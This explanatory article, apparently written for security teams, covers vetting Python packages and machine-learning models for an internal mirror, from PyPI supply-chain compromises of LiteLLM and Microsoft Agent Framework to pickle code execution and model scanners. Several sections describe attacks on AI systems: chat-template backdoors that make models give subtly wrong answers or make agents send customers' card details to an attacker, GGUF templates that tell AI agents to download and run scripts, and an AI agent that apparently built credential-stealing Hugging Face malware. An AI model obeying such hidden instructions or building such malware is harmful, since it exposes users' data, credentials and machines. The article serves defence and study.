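False-negative rates are harder to measure because nobody has a full list of the malware that a scanner missed on a live registry. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) describes a detector called PyGuard, whose developers found 219 malicious packages on PyPI between March and June 2024 that others had not yet caught. PyPI confirmed and removed them all. Users and automated systems had downloaded them 39,420 times in three months. Existing checks had therefore missed at least these 219 packages, but the number that PyGuard also missed is unknown.

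Of the malicious packages, 94.4% attacked during installation and another 4.2% attacked when a program loaded the package. A mirror that serves only wheels would block attacks that depend on a setup script. But it would also block harmless packages that come only as source code, and attackers could move their code to a part of the package that runs later.

PyGuard took an average of 34 seconds to scan a package. Scanning transformers and its 16 dependencies one after another would take nearly ten minutes, which is too long for a developer to wait at every installation. A minimum release age gives the mirror time to scan packages in advance. If it scans new releases of the packages it already holds as soon as they appear, the results will be ready long before those releases reach the minimum age.

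### PyPI's quarantine

Until August 2024, PyPI's administrators responded to malware reports mainly by deleting the project, which is very hard to reverse. Since then, they have also been able to quarantine a project, which hides it from installers and stops its owner from changing it until an administrator clears or deletes it. In the first few months they quarantined about 140 projects and cleared one, according to PyPI's *Project Quarantine*. The cleared project had also broken PyPI's rules by disguising its code, and its owner fixed this. Administrators seem to have made very few mistakes, but these figures don't measure a scanner's error rate, because a person chose which reports to act on.

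At that time PyPI planned to quarantine projects automatically after enough credible reports, for example from two trusted researchers or from one researcher and one ordinary user. Automatic quarantine was in use by the time of the telnyx attack in 2026. The workload has grown since 2024. In *PSF Security Engineer Update (PyCon US 2026)*, Larson (2026) counted more than 2,800 malware reports in the year between two PyCon conferences, and Slashdot cites him as saying that the amount of malware published on and then removed from PyPI had risen 60% in a year. According to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook, PyPI still has only one full-time safety engineer, supported by volunteers and outside reporters.

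PyPI first built quarantine to cover a whole project, so one bad release can make every older version unavailable. A mirror's stored copies can keep builds running during a quarantine, but they may include the bad release. PyGuard's developers found more than 4,500 malicious packages in major downstream mirrors. A mirror that copies releases immediately and only hides them during the waiting period must therefore check whether PyPI has removed or quarantined a release before serving it.

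### Eight packages that hid their malware together

In December 2026, researchers at the security company Island described a campaign of eight malicious PyPI packages, which had been active since September 25. The Hacker News' *8 Malicious PyPI Packages Use Python Dependencies as Keys to Unlock Hidden* (2026) explains how the attacker divided the malware. One package, mailreader, is a working email-reading library with malicious data in what looks like a settings file. The code that opens this data is in a second package, confext, from a different PyPI account. When scanned separately, mailreader looks like a program loading its settings, and confext looks like a tool for reading settings files.

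The malware also stays encrypted unless the program has already loaded a common library for making web requests, as developers' programs often have. A scanner that runs mailreader by itself won't have loaded that library, so it would find nothing wrong, even though running a suspicious package in isolation is normally a good way to see what it does.

A mirror could instead install a package on an isolated test machine with all its dependencies and the libraries its developers normally use. This would have given the scanner a better chance of detecting the attack, although no test can cover every combination of packages or every order in which programs load them. A week's wait would have held back the versions released in December, but packages from earlier in the ten-week campaign could have been old enough to pass. A human reviewer might also have missed mailreader, since it worked as described.

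The disguised settings file was in pickle format, as many model files are. A model-file scanner might have flagged it, but only if the mirror had identified the file by its contents instead of its name.

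## What is harder about vetting machine-learning libraries?

Pip installs a machine-learning library like any other package, so all of a mirror's package rules apply to it. But much of the code in these libraries is not human-readable, and many of the files come from servers other than PyPI. The libraries also tend to run on machines that hold valuable credentials.

### Compiled code

Python is slow at arithmetic, so libraries such as PyTorch do most calculations in faster languages like C++. A compiler turns that code into machine instructions before release. A PyTorch wheel for Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) can approach a gigabyte, nearly all of it compiled. A reviewer can read the source code on GitHub, but that doesn't show that the compiled files users run were made from it. PyTorch's Linux builds for Nvidia GPUs also depend on packages from Nvidia, which keeps the source code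 of most of them private.

An organisation could compile the library itself, as Level 4 of the S2C2F framework recommends. For PyTorch, this can take hours and requires matching versions of the compiler and Nvidia's tools. The compiled file can replace the official one, but the two are unlikely to be identical, so comparing them can't easily show whether someone tampered with the official file.

### One version, many builds

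Pip uses a wheel's file name to decide whether the wheel is compatible with a machine. The long-standing naming format covers the Python version, operating system and processor type, but has no field for the GPU. PyTorch therefore compiles each release several times and adds a label to the version number to identify each build. For example, 2.6.0+cu124 is version 2.6.0 for CUDA 12.4, Nvidia's system for running programs on its GPUs. Other builds are for AMD's equivalent, ROCm, or for machines without a GPU. PyPI does not accept version numbers with these labels, so PyTorch offers most of the builds on its own server, with a separate index for each type of build.

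This complicates several admission rules. Each build is a different file with its own hash, so approving one does not cover the others. A vulnerability rule has to treat 2.5.1+cu121 as a build of 2.5.1. If an index leaves out upload times, the mirror can only enforce a minimum release age by counting from the day it first detected each file.

A mirror that combines all of PyTorch's indexes behind one address could also give AMD builds to Linux users with Nvidia GPUs. When several builds of one version are available, pip ranks their labels partly in alphabetical order, and "rocm" comes after "cpu" and "cu124". The mirror therefore needs a separate address for each type of GPU.

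The torchtriton attack of December 2022 worked because pip searched two package indexes. PyTorch's installation instructions included `--extra-index-url` to add the project's own server, so pip looked for torchtriton, a compiler for GPU code, both there and on PyPI, and installed a malicious package with the same name from PyPI. The malicious program ran only when other code loaded the package, so a scanner that monitored only the installation would have missed it. The program collected environment variables, which often contain passwords, and up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory.

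After PyTorch learned of the attack on December 30, it renamed the dependency pytorch-triton and registered that name on PyPI with a placeholder. It later changed its standard instructions to use `--index-url`, so that pip searches only PyTorch's server.

A mirror can prevent this if it tracks which index each package should come from. An administrator has to list the packages that should come from PyTorch's server and update the list when a new release adds a dependency. The mirror should not prefer PyTorch's server for every package, because that server also carries copies of common libraries such as numpy, some of which may be old.

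### Frequent releases and valuable credentials

Some of these libraries change quickly. LiteLLM, for example, has given each weekly release a new minor version number since April 2026, and it went from 1.100.0 in early September to 1.107.0 on October 21. A reviewer who read every version would have to start again each week. A mirror with a seven-day minimum release age would usually be about one version behind.

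Some of the releases contain fixes that users need quickly. On October 14, *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that LiteLLM users should patch immediately. Two weeks later, LiteLLM (2026) announced that it would offer fixes for the most severe flaws through a private registry before releasing them publicly. It argued that attackers can use AI agents to work out a flaw from the published fix before users have time to upgrade. The private registry is one more source for a mirror to connect to. Public vulnerability databases will not list these flaws yet, so a mirror that relies on a database to identify urgent fixes would delay these fixes.

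LiteLLM is also valuable to attackers because companies run it as a gateway to many language models. The gateway's database holds the keys for every model provider a company uses, so one compromised server can expose them all. Other computers used for machine learning often hold Hugging Face tokens, which can give access to private models and datasets, and credentials for the cloud storage that holds training data. Attackers have also targeted model companies' own libraries. According to LiteLLM, in May 2026 they published a malicious version of mistralai, Mistral's Python library, in a campaign that also hit more than 170 npm packages.

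### LiteLLM 1.107.0

The October attack was LiteLLM's second compromise of 2026. In March, attackers published the malicious releases 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 with a PyPI credential stolen through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used in its build process. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the releases were online for about 40 minutes, but PyPI's incident report gives 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI's figure is probably more accurate, since PyPI blocked the files. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the program and its dependencies, was unaffected because it used specific, fixed versions of them.

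LiteLLM then strengthened its release process, as Park (2026) describes in *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격*, a post on the Korean PyTorch forum. It moved releases to a separate code repository, began signing its Docker images, and adopted Trusted Publishing, which lets a project's build pipeline upload to PyPI without a stored password. These measures make it harder to publish from outside the pipeline, but in October the attacker used the pipeline itself.

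*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a key that LiteLLM had exposed five months earlier. The timeline below combines that account with Park's more exact publication times and Martin's (2026) report, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*.

| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| May 27 | LiteLLM accidentally publishes the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. Staff remove the file but do not revoke the key. |
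| October 10 | The attacker uses the key to enter the tool and takes a token that gives owner-level control of LiteLLM's code repositories. |
| October 13 | Someone registers a web address resembling LiteLLM's, which the malware later uses to receive stolen data. |
| October 21, 11:39 | LiteLLM's pipeline publishes 1.107.0 on PyPI. Malicious Docker images follow at 11:46. |
| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM learns of the malicious release. |
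| 13:23 | The release is no longer available on PyPI. |
| 14:20 | LiteLLM finishes removing the Docker images. |
| By about 16:10 | The attacker is testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they can reach. |

The attacker first tried and failed to change the release repository through the normal approval process. They then used the owner's token to switch off its protections and point the pipeline at their own copy of the code. A release normally needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office, but LiteLLM had relaxed that rule the same week to release more often, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker had tokens from two engineers as well as the owner, and used one account to start the release and another to approve it. Jensen and Wang note that someone with the owner's token could have removed the approval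 rule anyway.

Reading LiteLLM's public source code would not have revealed the malware. *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) found it only in the seven wheels, which covered Linux, macOS and Windows. The source archive on PyPI had a single suspicious line, which told the build tool to include an extra folder, but that folder was missing from the archive.

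The malware ran whenever Python started on the machine, even if no program used LiteLLM. Pip is a Python program, so running pip to install a clean version would start the malware again. Park therefore advises users to delete the malicious files first. On Linux and macOS, the malware also left a program running that checked every hour for new instructions.

The security company Wiz reports about 49,000 downloads of the release. Park points out that this figure includes downloads by mirrors and build caches, so the number of infected machines is unknown.

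### Microsoft Agent Framework

Microsoft's Agent Framework is a library for building AI agents. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026) reports that Microsoft published version 1.26.0 on November 12, 2026. At 20:35 UTC on November 17, someone published a malicious version 1.26.1, followed by 1.26.2 at 21:08. Both had disappeared from PyPI by about 21:30.

The package gets about 190,000 downloads a month. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* warns that a project could have installed a malicious version by requesting version 1.26 or newer. Automated builds were at greatest risk because the malware could use whatever access the build had.

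As in the LiteLLM attack, the malware ran every time Python started. It searched mainly for credentials for Microsoft's Azure cloud service, but also for keys to OpenAI and Hugging Face. The second release could request temporary credentials from GitHub's build service, which in some setups give access to Azure without a stored password. This release used different file names from the first, so an organisation that searched only for the first release's files would have missed it.

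The attacker sent the stolen data to a free public web service that stores a limited number of messages. Read found that the service had captured at most 50 messages. Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft Agent Framework* (2026) reported that Microsoft advised users to rebuild affected systems and replace any credentials that might have leaked. By November 22, Microsoft had not said how the attacker gained access, according to KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026).

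Version 1.26.1 probably did not come through Microsoft's normal release process. Microsoft usually publishes a wheel, a source archive and a matching version of a companion package. This release had only a wheel, depended on the old version of the companion package, and had no matching GitHub release.

### Which rules would have stopped these releases?

| Admission rule | LiteLLM 1.107.0 | Agent Framework 1.26.1 and 1.26.2 |
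|---|---|---|
| Minimum release age of one day | Stops it | Stops both |
| Only exact versions that someone has reviewed | Stops it unless the reviewer approves it | Stops both unless the reviewer approves them |
| Allowlist of package names | Admits it | Admits both |
| Block known vulnerabilities | Admits it | Admits both |
| Block packages on a malware list | Admits it until the list includes it | Admits each until the list includes it |
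| Refuse a less secure upload method than before | Admits it | Probably stops 1.26.1, if the registry recorded how earlier releases arrived |
| Require a source archive if earlier releases had one | Admits it | Stops 1.26.1 |
| Hold releases that add files Python runs at startup | Stops it | Stops both |

A one-day wait is the simplest rule that works in both cases, since PyPI removed each release in less than two hours. But it has to cover every route into the organisation. LiteLLM's malicious code also arrived in Docker images, including the one labelled "latest", and a rule for Python packages would not have held those back.

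If a team had responded to the October 14 warning by exempting all LiteLLM releases from the waiting period, its mirror would have admitted version 1.107.0 as soon as it came out a week later. Likewise, a mirror that approved trusted publishers in advance, including Microsoft, would have admitted both malicious versions of Agent Framework.

Checking signatures would not have helped with the LiteLLM release because, as LiteLLM wrote, its own pipeline "built, signed and published" it. The project has since stopped signing its images with a stored key and now ties signatures to the pipeline's identity. This protects against a stolen key but not against someone who controls the pipeline.

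Comparing the wheel with the public source code would have exposed the extra files, but this check is hard to turn into a rule. Singh found five edited files in the source archive, and four of the edits also appear in LiteLLM's genuine releases. A rule requiring an exact match would have blocked those genuine releases too. It would also need an exception for compiled code, which is never in the source.

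Looking for new startup files is more practical. A wheel is a zip archive, so the mirror can quickly list its contents without running anything. A few legitimate packages, such as setuptools, install startup files, but the mirror can avoid most false alarms by comparing each release with the previous one and holding only those that add a startup file. This would have caught both attacks. The March attack on LiteLLM also used code that ran at startup, according to The Hacker News' *LiteLLM Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Delivering Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (2026). However, only version 1.82.8 had a startup file. The rule would have missed version 1.82.7, because its malware was in the library's ordinary code, which runs only when a program uses it.

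### When an old library makes a model dangerous

A vulnerability in a library that opens model files can undo the checks on the models. PyTorch's traditional format for saved models is based on pickle, so a malicious file can run code when a program opens it. PyTorch has a loading option meant to prevent this by permitting only approved operations. In April 2025 the project disclosed that in version 2.5.1 and earlier, a specially made file could run code even with that option switched on (CVE-2025-32434).

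PyTorch had already fixed the flaw in version 2.6.0, released that January. For almost three months, a mirror that checked vulnerability databases would not have flagged 2.5.1. During that time, a security team might reasonably have approved pickle-based models provided staff used the safe loading option. After the disclosure, that approval was sound only for machines with 2.6.0 or later.

Blocking the old version at the mirror does not remove it from machines that already have it, and some users cannot upgrade. For example, PyTorch stopped publishing wheels for Macs with Intel processors after version 2.2, so users of those Macs can't get the fix from an official wheel. The mirror should therefore record which library versions each model's approval depends on. For machines that have to keep an old version, the organisation can allow only models in safetensors, a format that holds numbers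 and no instructions.

Hugging Face built a similar rule into transformers, which no longer opens pickle-based weights with a version of PyTorch older than 2.6. This helps people who load models through a recent version of transformers, but not those who use PyTorch directly.

### Packages that AI assistants invent

AI coding assistants sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. An attacker can register one of these names and wait for an assistant to suggest it again. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation named this slopsquatting, after typosquatting.

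Spracklen and colleagues (2025), in *We Have a Package for You!*, used 16 language models to generate 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended and 21.7% of those that open models recommended did not exist. The models invented more than 205,000 different package names. The researchers also reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented name, ten more times each. In 43% of cases the same name came back every time, so an attacker could find useful names by asking the models ordinary programming questions.

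These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often assistants in late 2026 make this mistake. Many current assistants can also search the web or look up a package before recommending it. But a lookup shows only that a package exists, so a name will pass the check once an attacker has registered it.

Language models' answers often included instructions to install a package called huggingface-cli, which did not exist. Hugging Face's command-line tool had that name, but the package that contains it is called huggingface_hub. Bar Lanyado, a researcher at Lasso Security, noticed the mistake and uploaded an empty package under the invented name. He reported in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* (2024) that it received more than 30,000 downloads in three months. The installation instructions for one of Alibaba's public research projects also included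 the huggingface-cli package.

A curated repository stops these packages, as it does typosquats. A waiting period is less reliable against them, because a package with few users can easily pass the minimum release age before an assistant recommends it.

Organisations that don't want to approve every package can require approval only for names that the mirror has never served before. They can also check the mirror's logs for requested names that don't exist on PyPI. If several developers or AI agents have requested the same one, an AI assistant probably invented it, and the organisation can add it to its denylist before anyone registers it.

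## How can a model file run code?

Package rules cover the library that opens a model, but the model's own files can also contain code. A program using a model holds it in memory as connected objects, including layers, settings and large arrays of numbers called tensors. Serialisation writes these objects to a file, and deserialisation rebuilds them from it.

*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides model file formats into two groups. Data-based formats, such as safetensors and GGUF (a single-file format for running language models locally), store values in a fixed layout, and the program that opens the file already contains the code to build a model from them. Code-based formats store instructions for rebuilding the objects. These formats can save almost any object, including a new kind of layer that no library supports yet, but the program that opens the file must follow its instructions.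 Pickle, which comes with Python, is a widely used code-based format.

### How pickle rebuilds an object

A pickle file is a list of short instructions that Python follows once, in order, with no loops or conditions. Python keeps unfinished work on a stack, a pile where instructions add items to the top or remove them. At the stop instruction, Python returns the object on top.

Suppose a program saves the date December 5, 2026. The file contains instructions to find Python's date type and call it with four bytes of data. The table lists the instructions in order, except for a few that only do bookkeeping.

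| Instruction | What it does | Stack afterwards, bottom to top |
|---|---|---|
| Add text | Adds the name of a Python module | "datetime" |
| Add text | Adds the name of something in that module | "datetime", "date" |
| Import | Takes off both names and adds the date type they refer to | date type |
| Add bytes | Adds the year, month and day as four bytes | date type, bytes 7, 234, 12, 5 |
| Group | Turns the bytes into a list of arguments | date type, argument list |
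| Call | Takes off both items, calls the date type with the arguments and adds the result | December 5, 2026 |
| Stop | Returns the date to the program | empty |

The first two bytes give the year, since 7 × 256 + 234 = 2026.

Qin and colleagues group the instructions that matter for security into those that import, call or alter Python objects. Rebuilding a date uses instructions that import and call objects. A model's pickle also uses instructions that alter them, for example when it creates an empty table of layers and then fills it in.

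The names in the first two rows are ordinary text. Unless the program loading the file restricts pickle, it will import and call any function that Python can find under the names in the file. An attacker can therefore name a function that runs operating-system commands and supply a command as its argument. Python runs the command while loading the file, before anyone uses the model. The remaining instructions can still rebuild a working model, so the user may notice nothing. Instructions that alter objects can also do harm, because they can change objects outside the model that other parts of the program rely on. According to *PickleBall* (2025), a paper on loading pickled models more safely, people have publicised these dangers since 2011.

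### Why models still use pickle

Harmless models also need to import and call functions. A model saved by PyTorch normally calls functions that rebuild its tensors. Some YOLO models, which find objects in images, also call custom functions to rebuild the part that makes the detections. A mirror that refused every pickle containing an import or a call would refuse nearly all of these models along with the malicious ones.

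Pickle is much less common among new models than it used to be. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) cites an estimate that 80% of openly shared models used it in 2023. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month, and found pickle-based models in 929 (9.3%). The samples differ, so the size of the decline is uncertain.

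An organisation is still likely to encounter pickle files. The 929 repositories held 9,544 pickle-based files, some of them from OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM, and the most popular had 7.2 million downloads a month. Older models also stay in use. *PickleFuzzer* cites a finding that monthly downloads of repositories with pickle models rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion over the two years to March 2025.

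### Files inside other files

A mirror cannot reliably identify pickles by file name. Qin and colleagues searched for 13 file extensions that can indicate a pickle and found 10,125 candidate files. Hugging Face had no valid scan result for 1,266 of them, so the researchers checked those themselves and found that 580 did not need pickle. Failing to recognize a pickle is more dangerous, as with mailreader's disguised settings file.

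Many model files are archives. PyTorch's usual format is a ZIP archive that holds a pickle and separate files of raw numbers. NeMo, Nvidia's toolkit for building models, uses TAR archives, which can contain a PyTorch file. The loading library finds the pickle in the archive, follows its instructions and connects the results to the numbers. A mirror has to unpack each archive the way that library would, or it may inspect the wrong part and miss the pickle that will run.

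Keras, another deep-learning library, also saves models as ZIP archives in its current format. Most layers are standard types that the file only has to name. A Lambda layer, however, contains a Python function written by the model's developer, and the saved file can include that function in compiled form. Current versions of Keras block such functions from loading unless the user turns off a setting called safe mode. A mirror cannot control that setting on a user's machine, so it can check the file's description of the model for Lambda layers and hold any file that has one.

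### Python files in the repository

A model can also come with ordinary Python code. The transformers library has code for many model designs, so the repository for a standard design needs only weights and settings. If a new design needs code that transformers lacks, its developer can put Python files in the repository and refer to them in the settings, as DeepSeek did for its R1 model.

By default, transformers prompts the user for approval before running these files. A user can approve in advance by setting `trust_remote_code=True`. Transformers then downloads the files and runs them with the same permissions as the user's own programs. This can happen even if the weights are in safetensors format, because the code is in a separate file.

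*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) measured how common such code is on five model hubs.

| Hub | Share with custom code | Repositories with custom code | All repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 1.7% | 36,697 | 2,107,935 |
| OpenCSG | 3.2% | 6,165 | 192,556 |
| ModelScope | 4.6% | 3,193 | 68,736 |
| PyTorch Hub | 100% | 26 | 26 |
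| OpenMMLab | 100% | 16 | 16 |

The roughly 46,000 repositories with custom code contained 128,487 Python files. Many were leftovers or separate tools that don't run when the model loads. The researchers started from the files the library opens first, traced which files loading could reach, and counted 67,009 files. Python programs can decide while running which other files to load, so the true number may be somewhat higher.

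The study did not establish how many of the repositories were malicious. One code checker flagged 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, but 78% of its findings there were `assert` statements, a common and usually harmless way to test an assumption. A malware-signature tool flagged 7%, and most of its matches were for a 3D graphics file format. Four scanners that Hugging Face or its users rely on, including PickleScan, found nothing in the code that could run during loading. These scanners mainly inspect saved model files, so this result is weak evidence that the Python code was safe.

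Protection varied among the five hubs the researchers reviewed in October 2025. Hugging Face scanned every upload automatically. OpenMMLab's maintainers reviewed each contribution, which is practical for 16 repositories. The researchers found no documented automatic scanning on the other three. None of the five isolated custom code from the rest of the user's machine.

The permission option works only if people understand it. Siddiq and colleagues read 612 online discussions about the option and its PyTorch Hub equivalent. Many users thought it only let the library read descriptive information about a model. Others confused it with choosing a fixed version of the repository. These are separate decisions. If a user permits code without fixing the version, the developer can later change what runs.

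Software flaws have also weakened the safeguard. Mascellino's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (July 2026) reported three flaws in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating models. They let a malicious repository run code on any machine that loaded it. A less serious flaw affected transformers. Versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 could save one kind of Python file before asking the user for permission, according to *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026), a notice from CERT/CC, a US vulnerability coordination centre. The library did not run the file without consent, but the file stayed on the disk even if the user refused, and a later load that the user trusted might use it. CERT/CC knew of no fix when it published the notice on September 1.

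A mirror can detect whether a repository contains code, but not whether a user will permit remote code to run. It could hold every repository with Python files until someone has read those files, which would affect fewer than one in 50 repositories on Hugging Face. The reviewer should also read the settings, because in transformers they can refer to Python files in another repository, which would need its own review.

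### Chat templates

A language model reads one continuous text, while a chat program stores a conversation as separate messages from the user, the assistant and the operator. A chat template is a small program that combines these messages into the text the model expects, with markers showing who wrote what. Most templates are written in Jinja2, a language with conditions and loops. GGUF files usually contain their template. Models in other formats tend to keep it in a separate settings file, so choosing the safetensors format does not remove it.

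The software that runs the model also runs the template every time the model responds, which creates two risks. First, the template may run commands on the computer. llama-cpp-python, a library for running GGUF models, had a flaw that allowed this until its developers restricted what templates can do in 2024. Second, the template may change what the model reads, for instance by adding an instruction that the user never sees. Restricting the template language does not prevent this, because templates are meant to add text.

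In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested the second risk on 18 open models from seven families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. They left the weights unchanged and added fewer than ten lines to each template. If the user's message contained a certain phrase, the template inserted an instruction to give plausible but wrong answers. The researchers asked each model 500 factual questions under each of four conditions, with the original or altered template and with or without the phrase.

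Average accuracy was 90% with the original template and no phrase. It fell to 15% when the altered template and the phrase were used together. With only one of the two, accuracy stayed within about two percentage points of the original on average, so ordinary testing of a downloaded model would be unlikely to reveal the change. The wrong answers were also fluent and close to the truth, which makes them hard to spot.

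The attack relies on the model's ability to follow instructions, not on a flaw in the model. A template can place text where the operator's instructions normally go, and developers train models to prioritize those instructions. Fogel and colleagues found that models that followed instructions more faithfully were also easier to attack this way, though they did not establish a causal link. *BadTemplate* (2026), a separate study, also describes hiding an instruction in the template so that it appears among the operator's instructions.

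Changing the software that runs the model had little effect on the attack's success rate. When the researchers repeated their tests with three of the models on four programs (llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang), the rate differed by less than five percentage points on average.

The consequences are more serious if the model controls an agent that can take actions. In one demonstration, an agent was buying goods from a test shop. When it reached the payment form, it followed an instruction in the template to send the customer's name, address and card details to the researchers' server. It did this in all four trials, then completed the purchase as usual. On AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks, three models with altered templates carried out the attacker's goal 61%, 69% and 19% of the time. The model with the lowest rate often ran out of room for its reasoning or worked only on the user's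 task, and the researchers do not consider it safer.

Defences against malicious instructions in emails or web pages made little difference, because the template's text does not come from either source. On a second set of tasks, one defence cut the attack's success rate against one model from 83% to 36%, but the agent failed all its legitimate tasks.

Fogel and colleagues also uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face. The site's scans raised no warning on the one they documented. The scans look for malware and unsafe pickles, but a template is plain text that uses only permitted features.

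A mirror can do better by comparing a downloaded template with the one the model's original developer published. This matters most for GGUF files, because developers often release only full-size weights and leave volunteers to make the smaller GGUF versions that people run. Fogel and colleagues object that many organisations customise templates for good reasons, so the comparison would raise too many false alarms across a whole hub. The work looks manageable for a single organisation, because the roughly 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026 had only 3,130 distinct chat templates. A mirror could keep fingerprints of the templates its staff have reviewed and hold back only files whose template doesn't match one of them.

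### Malicious GGUF files on Hugging Face

Attackers were using chat templates by November 2026. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on November 26. The scan found five malicious GGUF models, which had 2,428 downloads by the next day. It looked only for malicious templates and data hidden in GGUF files, so it would not have found every harmful model on the site.

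One account had published two of the models. Each file had a Windows program stored after the weights, in a part of the file that the software that runs GGUF models never reads. The program could steal passwords and give the attacker remote control of the computer. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the files had harmless templates when the attacker uploaded them. On November 26 the attacker replaced the templates with ones that instructed the model to begin every answer with a command. A user who copied and ran that command would start the hidden program.

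A second account had published the other three models. In their templates, a common phrase triggered an instruction to download and run a script, aimed at any AI agent that could run commands.

The 2,428 downloads don't show how many computers were infected, because one person can download a file several times and loading any of these models was not enough to cause an infection. The first account's models made up 1,946 of the downloads, and anyone who downloaded them before November 26 got the hidden program without the template that told people how to start it. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Hugging Face later disabled all five models, but a copy of one was still available on Ollama, another site for sharing models.

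Antivirus software and pickle scanners raised no alert on the files. Yet the hidden program is easy to detect without running anything, because a GGUF file's header shows where the weights should end. A mirror can compare that position with the file's size and hold any file that is too long. The safetensors loader makes a similar check and rejects files with extra data.

The late change of template is harder to handle. Each change to a Hugging Face repository creates a new version called a commit. If a mirror had approved one of these models on November 25 and then followed its latest version, it would have delivered the new template a day later. Approval should therefore apply to a single commit. A minimum release age should also count from the commit, not from the repository's creation, because an attacker can let a harmless repository age before changing it.

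### A malicious model with no weights

On November 24, 2026, two days before Malspark's scan, JFrog published *The Agent That Robbed Itself*, which describes 13 malicious or experimental repositories that one Hugging Face account had created that day. JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built and tested them for an unidentified person, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026).

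The first repository was labelled as a small Llama model. Its Python files, two pickles and chat template were each meant to run code. The code in the Python files and pickles collected passwords and keys from any machine it ran on and uploaded them to another of the account's Hugging Face repositories. Fourteen seconds after the repository was published, the code ran on the agent's own machine, in what JFrog took to be a test, and published the agent's OpenAI key and database password.

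Up-to-date software would have blocked two of the three routes. PyTorch has used its safe loading option by default since version 2.6, and transformers restricts what templates can do. But some servers that run models do not restrict templates, and neither protection applies to Python files that the user has agreed to run.

Five hours later the account, under a new name, published a second model that relied on Python files alone. It had no weights, so scanners had no pickle to examine, and Hugging Face displayed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign that the code had run on a victim's machine.

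The second model had no weight files, so a mirror that checked only those would have had nothing to check. A mirror needs to vet the whole repository, including the settings, Python files, templates and the contents of any archives. A repository that is described as a language model but contains only code and settings deserves a closer look, though some legitimate projects publish code separately from weights.

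The approval should record the commit and a hash of every file, and the mirror should serve only those files. Reviewers can leave out files that staff do not need. For example, many repositories offer the same weights in both pickle and safetensors, and the mirror can keep just the safetensors copy.

A mirror could also have stopped the theft after the code ran. The code sent the stolen data to Hugging Face, which many machine-learning teams have to allow through their firewalls. If the organisation's machines had been able to reach Hugging Face only through a mirror that allowed downloads but not uploads, the code could not have sent the data out.

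## How well do model scanners find malicious files?

A model scanner inspects a model file without loading it, so malicious code in the file should not be able to run. Most scanners focus on pickle files because a program that opens one follows the instructions in it. A typical scan has four steps.

1. The scanner finds the pickle instructions, which may be inside one or more archives.
2. It reads the instructions without following them and lists every function or other object they import.
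3. It compares the imports with a denylist of dangerous items, an allowlist of approved items, or both.
4. It reports what it found, or reports an error if it could not read the file.

A mistake at any step can let a malicious file through. If the scanner misses some of the instructions in step 1, it doesn't check their imports. If a dangerous function is missing from the denylist, the file passes step 3.

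### Scanning with lists

ModelScan, a free tool from the security company Protect AI, mainly uses a denylist, so it raises an alarm only when a file imports something already known to be dangerous. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) explains why such a list is hard to complete. Python has few functions that are dangerous in themselves, but many ordinary library functions call one of them internally, and a denylist would have to include those too.

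Fickling, a scanner from the security company Trail of Bits, flags any import that isn't on its allowlist. According to *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner*, an approved import must not be able to run code, read or change parts of other objects, import anything further, or open another saved object. The default allowlist has only a few basic Python types, so Fickling flags almost any real model. Trail of Bits therefore made a longer allowlist for machine learning, based on 3,000 files from popular Hugging Face repositories. In the company's own test, Fickling caught every malicious file with the longer list and passed 99% of the safe ones. The safe files also came from public Hugging Face repositories, so the pass rate could be lower for unusual models or an organisation's own.

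PickleScan, which Hugging Face runs on uploaded files, has a list of safe imports and a list of dangerous ones. An import on neither list counts as unknown, and the user has to decide whether to trust it. To help users decide, Hugging Face shows each pickle file's imports on its website, according to *Pickle Scanning*. Liu and colleagues doubt that this works. They argue that users get used to ignoring the warnings because harmless models often have unfamiliar imports, and that a dangerous function can have an innocent name.

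Qin and colleagues collected Hugging Face's verdicts on 8,859 pickle-based files from popular recent repositories. The site had labelled 5,840 of them "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The researchers inspected all 21 "unsafe" files and found nothing malicious. Someone from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, also asked in a forum thread, *Unsafe classification and false-positive*, how to contest an "unsafe" label on a model that CIRCL had published.

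### Judging what a file does with its imports

Most of the 21 files were YOLO image models. They import a standard Python function that looks up part of an object by name. An attacker can use this function to reach something dangerous, but YOLO needs it to rebuild its detection layer. A scanner that checks only the function's name can't tell the two uses apart.

Qin and colleagues designed DITTO to tell them apart. It works as follows.

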